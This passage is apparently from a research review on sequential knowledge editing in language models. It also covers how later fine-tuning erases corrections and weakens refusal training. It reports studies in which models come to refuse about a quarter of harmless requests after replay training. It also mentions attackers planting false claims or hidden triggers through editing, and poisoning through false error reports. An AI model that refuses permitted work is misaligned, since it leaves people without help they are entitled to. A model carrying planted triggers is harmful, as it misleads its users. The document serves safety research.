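Without merging, LoRA worked fairly well for the first 100,000 edits, but accuracy then fell to or below the unedited level. With merging, the models learned more slowly at first but overtook the unmerged ones at about 100,000 edits. Later updates also improved some earlier answers. When the researchers kept half of each change instead of a quarter, the models learned more at first but lost more later. Using larger LoRA matrices (rank 64 instead of 4) made updates less stable and ruined one of the models.

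Retrieval had its own kind of forgetting, in which accuracy on rewordings of older questions fell as the store grew because the search had more irrelevant entries to choose from. Two-step questions were harder still because they leave out the middle item, such as the iPod, so the search has little to match. The search found the first fact less than half the time and both facts for only 10% of questions. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than they could with the first one alone.

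Retrieval also roughly doubled the computing time for each question, including questions that needed no correction. Merged LoRA weights add nothing to that time.

### How far stored corrections generalise

The strongest objection from researchers who refine weights is that stored corrections often fail to generalise. When Ren, Song and colleagues edited the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sequence of ZsRE facts, GRACE answered 38% of the edited questions correctly but only 3% of the reworded ones. The unedited model also scored 3% on the reworded questions, so the corrections had not carried over to them. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also reports poor generalisation, alongside excellent locality, after 2,000 edits.

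Correcting one answer with GRACE doesn't update related answers either. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, which leaves its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compared its own weight update, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, with several other ways of storing corrections. It tested each method after the same 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. IKE puts demonstrations of the edit in the prompt. *MEMOIR* (2025) writes each edit into a small part of an added matrix and uses the input's activation pattern to decide which part to read.

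| Method | Edit success (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) | Inference time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 0.47 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 |

The weight update generalised best by far, and its locality was only 0.8 points below GRACE's. The batch-equivalent editor also generalised best on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. CounterFact is especially hard for GRACE because the dataset's generalisation prompts begin with irrelevant text, which can move the activation outside an entry's radius.

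The comparison left out plain text retrieval, which did well in experiments by Ren, Song and colleagues. They used SCR, which retrieves stored facts, filters them and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested with free generation after a full sequence of ZsRE edits, SCR scored 84.4% on the edited questions and 75.6% on rewordings, while AlphaEdit scored 69.5% and 55.5%. The gap was widest on questions that require using the new fact, for example by reversing a relation. On these, SCR scored 46.4% and AlphaEdit 8.6%.

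These two comparisons favour opposite sides, partly because each omits the other side's strongest method. Ren, Song and colleagues used the standard version of AlphaEdit and did not test LocFT-BF or CrispEdit. Liu's group tested no method that retrieves plain text. LocFT-BF scored 99.0% on 3,000 ZsRE edits, also with free generation. That is higher than SCR's score, but the models and judges differ. Not every method that keeps corrections outside the weights shares GRACE's poor generalisation.

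Retrieval has side effects as well, because irrelevant text in the prompt can change an answer. After a sequence of edits, SCR gave exactly the same output as the unedited model on 46% of unrelated questions, compared with 100% for GRACE, 67% for WISE and 1.3% for AlphaEdit. SCR's edit success rate fell as the store grew, from 97% with ten facts to 85% with a thousand.

Retrieval has another advantage with reasoning models. One edit to the DeepSeek model changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king. The edit had changed the model's first word but not the reasoning that followed. On this model, SCR scored 90% on both edited and reworded questions, while AlphaEdit scored 46% and 35%.

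### The cost of a growing store

GRACE's codebook grows as errors arrive. If developers wrapped the down-projection in one layer of Llama-3-8B, each entry would take 18,433 numbers, and 100,000 entries would take 1.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the number of weights in the model. Text is far more compact. All of WikiBigEdit comes to 6.9 million tokens.

The age of the entries may matter more than their size. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) objects that methods with added memory accumulate knowledge without removing outdated entries. With retrieval, an old answer and its replacement could both end up in the prompt. Once someone notices that a fact is out of date, deleting it from a text store is still much easier than removing it from the weights. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) adds that retrieval depends on search quality, is limited by the model's context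 length, and makes the system slower and more complex.

The delay matters more when people use the model often between edits. In the experiments by Ren, Song and colleagues, AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per answer. SCR took almost no time to store an edit, but 1.75 seconds per answer with 1,000 facts in the store. SCR therefore takes more time overall than AlphaEdit once the model gives more than about 15 answers per edit, and a busy service would give far more. LocFT-BF takes only 0.27 seconds per edit, so SCR would take more time than LocFT-BF after a single answer, ignoring differences in hardware and the time spent retraining on old edits.

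Weight-refining methods have also improved since Thede's experiments, which tested ROME, MEMIT and WISE. StableEdit still had 72.4% edit success after 500,000 edits, although its published scores are not directly comparable with Thede's.

Merging also works with more targeted fine-tuning. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained only the feed-forward part of one layer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, in each pass, stopped training on an edit once its loss was low enough. They then merged the result with the original model and kept only the largest weight changes. On ZsRE, the merged model had 97.0% edit success and 91.6% generalisation. It scored 79.4% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 79.6% before editing and 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a second experiment in the same paper, the merged model scored only 68.4% on C-Eval, so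 merging may not always restore general capability so fully.

Fu and colleagues' results also independently support repeated passes. With up to 30 training steps per edit, edit success was 75.7% when they took all of an edit's steps in one pass and 99.8% when they made 30 passes with one step per edit in each.

### Combining a store with weight updates

Developers can combine weight edits with retrieval. In *Improving Sequential Model Editing with Fact Retrieval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built a memory of corrected facts and used it to improve other editors. But adding weight edits to a good retrieval system can make it worse. In the experiments by Ren, Song and colleagues, retrieval raised AlphaEdit's success from 69.5% to 81.9%, but retrieval with the unedited model achieved 84.4%.

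*ALLOT* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) got better results by also keeping the weight changes separate from the model. It stores every fact as text and trains small LoRA adapters for the facts most likely to benefit. It loads an adapter only when a question resembles the facts that adapter covers. The table shows results for 500 CounterFact facts on Qwen3-0.6B.

| | Accuracy (%) | Facts with an adapter (%) | Estimated storage (MB) |
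|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 51.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Retrieval plus an adapter for every fact | 58.5 | 100 | 553 |
| ALLOT | 58.5 | 14.5 | 63 |

Combining adapters with retrieval probably helped because an adapter can't affect an answer unless the model loads it. Answers got worse on only 1% of 300 unrelated test questions. Adding an adapter to retrieval helped with 47% of the facts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 20% on the smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model, so retrieval alone may leave more room for improvement in larger models. The test used only 500 facts, so it's unclear whether the system would still choose the right adapter among 100,000.

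Developers can also use stored corrections as temporary fixes. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest using GRACE for urgent fixes between larger rounds of retraining. A stored correction can take effect at once while new errors collect in a buffer. Developers can delete the correction once the next retrained model gives the right answer without it.

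## What later fine-tuning does to earlier corrections and to safety training

Developers fine-tune deployed models for many reasons besides fixing errors, such as adapting them to legal work or adding a language. The loss for this training usually has no term for earlier corrections, so the training can undo them, just as a later correction can. It can also weaken the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

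### How many corrections survive

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits. They tested 254 combinations of model, editor, dataset, number of edits and fine-tuning method (full fine-tuning, LoRA or its variant DoRA). The table shows edit success for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

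| Edit success (%) | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

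Most models lost a substantial share of their edits, but the amount varied widely. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed more than 70% of the edit success on Llama-2, a model of similar size. The loss also depended on the fine-tuning data. When GPT-J received 100 MEMIT edits and was then fine-tuned with DoRA, edit success was 89.9% after training on the common-sense questions and 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, which contains many more facts.

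Cheng and colleagues also counted how many edits worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. The highest share they report is 25%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. But edit success in that test fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have failed if both figures used the same definition of success. With DoRA, success fell by 66 percentage points while the reported share of lost edits was zero. The success rates before and after fine-tuning are therefore a better guide than these counts.

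AlphaEdit's corrections were generally easier to erase than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama-2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by 35 points with AlphaEdit and by 10 with MEMIT. Cheng's group suggest that fine-tuning can freely change the directions in which AlphaEdit stores its edits, because the model's other knowledge doesn't use them. This explanation is incomplete, because a gradient step changes a weight matrix only along the keys of the training examples, so new data that didn't use those directions wouldn't change them. Either the new data does use them, or training other layers changes the keys that reach the edited layers.

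Losing a correction doesn't always bring back the original answer. In one CounterFact example, an edit made the model say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". Edits whose answers were common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than those with rare answers.

### Which layers matter

Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers during later fine-tuning did not protect corrections. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, edit success on CounterFact was 90.6% when they fine-tuned every layer, 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, and 57.8% when they fine-tuned only the edited ones. They conclude that training fewer layers erases more of the edits because each trained layer changes more.

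The 90.6% figure is doubtful. The main results for the same model, editor and edits are 52.4% with LoRA and 56.9% with DoRA, and 90.6% is exactly the score listed for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The figure for 100 edits also matches the GPT-2 XL score. If these are copying errors, training every layer erases at least as many edits as training only some layers.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, had more success with freezing layers. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned it on web text, factual statements, sentiment classification or instructions. The model generally lost edited facts more readily than facts it had learned in pretraining. But when they edited an early layer and then fine-tuned only the last eight of the model's 48 layers, it retained both kinds of fact equally well.

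The two findings are compatible if preserving an edit requires freezing every layer up to and including the edited one. Training an earlier layer changes the keys that reach the edited layer, which can then return a different value even though its own weights haven't changed. Training only later layers leaves the key and value intact, though it can still change how the model uses the value. Wen and Zhang made most of their edits one at a time, so their result may not hold for a model with thousands of corrections.

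### Lost corrections and planted edits

Developers who know which corrections they have made can test them after fine-tuning and repeat any that fail. With LocFT-BF, repeating 1,000 edits would take about five minutes. Developers could also mix the corrections into the new training data, as in replay. Corrections stored as text for retrieval don't need this repair. GRACE's keys, however, are activations from the original model, so they could stop matching the model's activations if fine-tuning changes earlier layers.

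Losing edits during fine-tuning can be useful when the edits are harmful. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which attackers used model editing to add false claims, biases or hidden triggers to a model. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it may remove some of these edits without knowing they were there. But this is not a dependable defence, since GPT-J kept almost all its edits after full fine-tuning. Training only the edited layers removed many edits from Llama-2, but accuracy on the new task reached only 65%, compared with 81% when training all layers. This method also requires knowing which layers were edited.

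### Safety training as earlier learning

Before release, developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened this behaviour. Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In all six task orders, the attack success rate ended higher than it began. On average, it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already complied with many harmful requests. A Gemma model was more resistant, and its rate rose from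 2.1% to 8.5%.

The damage from fine-tuning on a task depended on what came before it. Science questions added 4.6 points to Llama's rate when they came first, but 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last. Testing an update on the original model could therefore underestimate the harm it would do after several other updates.

One explanation, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado attribute to Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If later training makes a model less likely to begin with a refusal, the rest of the response changes too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns harmful requests into refusals. This would explain why safety behaviour is easy to lose and why developers can recover it.

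In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that most damage a model's safety. They chose 3,000 harmless examples according to the size of the gradient each produced in the original model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples with gradients near the median. Many of the high-gradient examples required a much shorter answer than the model would normally give.

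Like these examples, factual corrections have short answers to which the model initially gives a low probability. Bach and colleagues protect safety by leaving out high-gradient examples, but this would exclude many corrections, as would leaving out high-energy tokens. Putting the corrected answer in a fuller response might reduce the mismatch.

### Which continual-learning methods preserve refusals

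In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the first task in a continual-learning sequence and a user's fine-tuning data as the second. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. In the table, "attacks" means the attack success rate, and "score" means performance on the new task.

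| Method (%) | How it protects earlier learning | Maths, attacks | Maths, score | Sentiment, attacks | Sentiment, score | Code, attacks | Code, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | Penalty on important weights | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Penalty on changed internal representations | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
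| Dark Experience Replay | Matches the safe model's logits on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | Replay with a brief unlearning step | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | Removes parts of updates that conflict with stored safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| MagMax | Merges models by keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

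The three methods that stored safety examples kept attack success below 2%, usually with a small loss on the new task. They needed only 250 stored examples for mathematics and sentiment, or 5% of the task data. EWC did little to protect safety during mathematics training and more than halved the programming score. Merging harmed programming less than EWC did but preserved safety less well than replay.

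The choice of method mattered more when some of the user's data was harmful. When harmful examples replaced a tenth of the mathematics data, attack success was 2.3% with Dark Experience Replay, 2.7% with Learning without Forgetting and 16.6% with A-GEM. When they replaced a fifth, it was 3.5% with Dark Experience Replay but 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting, which has no stored safety examples to train on. A service that learns from user reports faces a similar risk if someone reports proper refusals as errors and annotators accept the reports.

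Penalties also protected safety unevenly in other experiments. Bach and colleagues trained models on four ordinary tasks in sequence and averaged attack success over the four stages. EWC reduced the average from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1. A KL penalty barely helped either model. Leaving out high-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 and 18.3% on Llama-3.1. This method kept average task performance about as good as plain fine-tuning did, but took 51% more computation.

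Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, used projection instead of a penalty. They calculated Fisher information from 500 safety examples and removed the parts of each update that lay in the directions most important to safety, much as CrispEdit does for general capability. After training on medicine, law and programming, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 43.6 on safety with plain LoRA, 52.1 with EWC and 79.6 with strict projection. Adding a less strict projection, a KL penalty and occasional replay raised the score to 85.2.

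These scores call for caution because each one averages results for refusals, truthfulness and bias. The starting score of 91.4 would require at least 74% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even if the other two results were perfect. The newer models that Bach and colleagues tested after fine-tuning scored between 38% and 50% on TruthfulQA. The ranking of methods may still hold, but the average doesn't show what share of refusals survived.

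### Refusing too much

Replay can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of training on the same 500 stored examples. One trains the model on supplied responses, which refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The other trains it to match the original model's logits, as in Dark Experience Replay. The table shows averages over three task orders. Unnecessary refusals were measured on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

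| Score (%) | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, unnecessary refusals | Llama-3, attack success | Llama-3, unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Training on supplied responses | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Matching original logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Training on supplied responses almost eliminated harmful compliance, but the models then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Matching the original logits kept both rates close to their original levels. This worked well for Llama, but it preserved Mistral's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

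These differences hardly showed in performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average programming score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 across all the fine-tuning methods. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in the stored examples from 30% to 50%, unnecessary refusals on a harder test fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders they tried, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. The best mixture therefore depends on how a developer weighs unnecessary refusals against successful attacks.

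### What editing benchmarks leave out

An editing method can have good general-capability scores and still damage safety. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* lists four usual criteria for long sequences of edits, none of them specifically about safety. Yang and colleagues based LocFT-BF's capability score on five benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. IFEval, one of the tests for CrispEdit, doesn't test this either. Ikram and colleagues name safety as a possible future application of CrispEdit.

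Bach's results show that common-sense and reading benchmarks can miss large differences in safety. On Llama-3.1, plain fine-tuning and training without high-gradient examples scored within 0.3 points of each other on each of four such benchmarks, but attack success averaged 44.2% with plain fine-tuning and 18.3% with the filtered data.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that, for most of the editors it tested, even a few dozen edits could weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. Early editors often damaged models in many other ways, so newer methods may not cause the same loss. Still, the result shows that developers need to test safety after edits as well as after larger rounds of fine-tuning.

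Newer editors could also protect refusals more directly. CrispEdit chooses its protected directions from Wikipedia text, which contains few refusals, and FisherEdit calculates importance from MMLU questions. Developers could add harmful requests with suitable refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers, to either dataset. They could also add keys from these requests to those that the recursive editor in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* is designed to preserve. This would add little computation to each edit, because these methods can calculate what to protect before the corrections begin.
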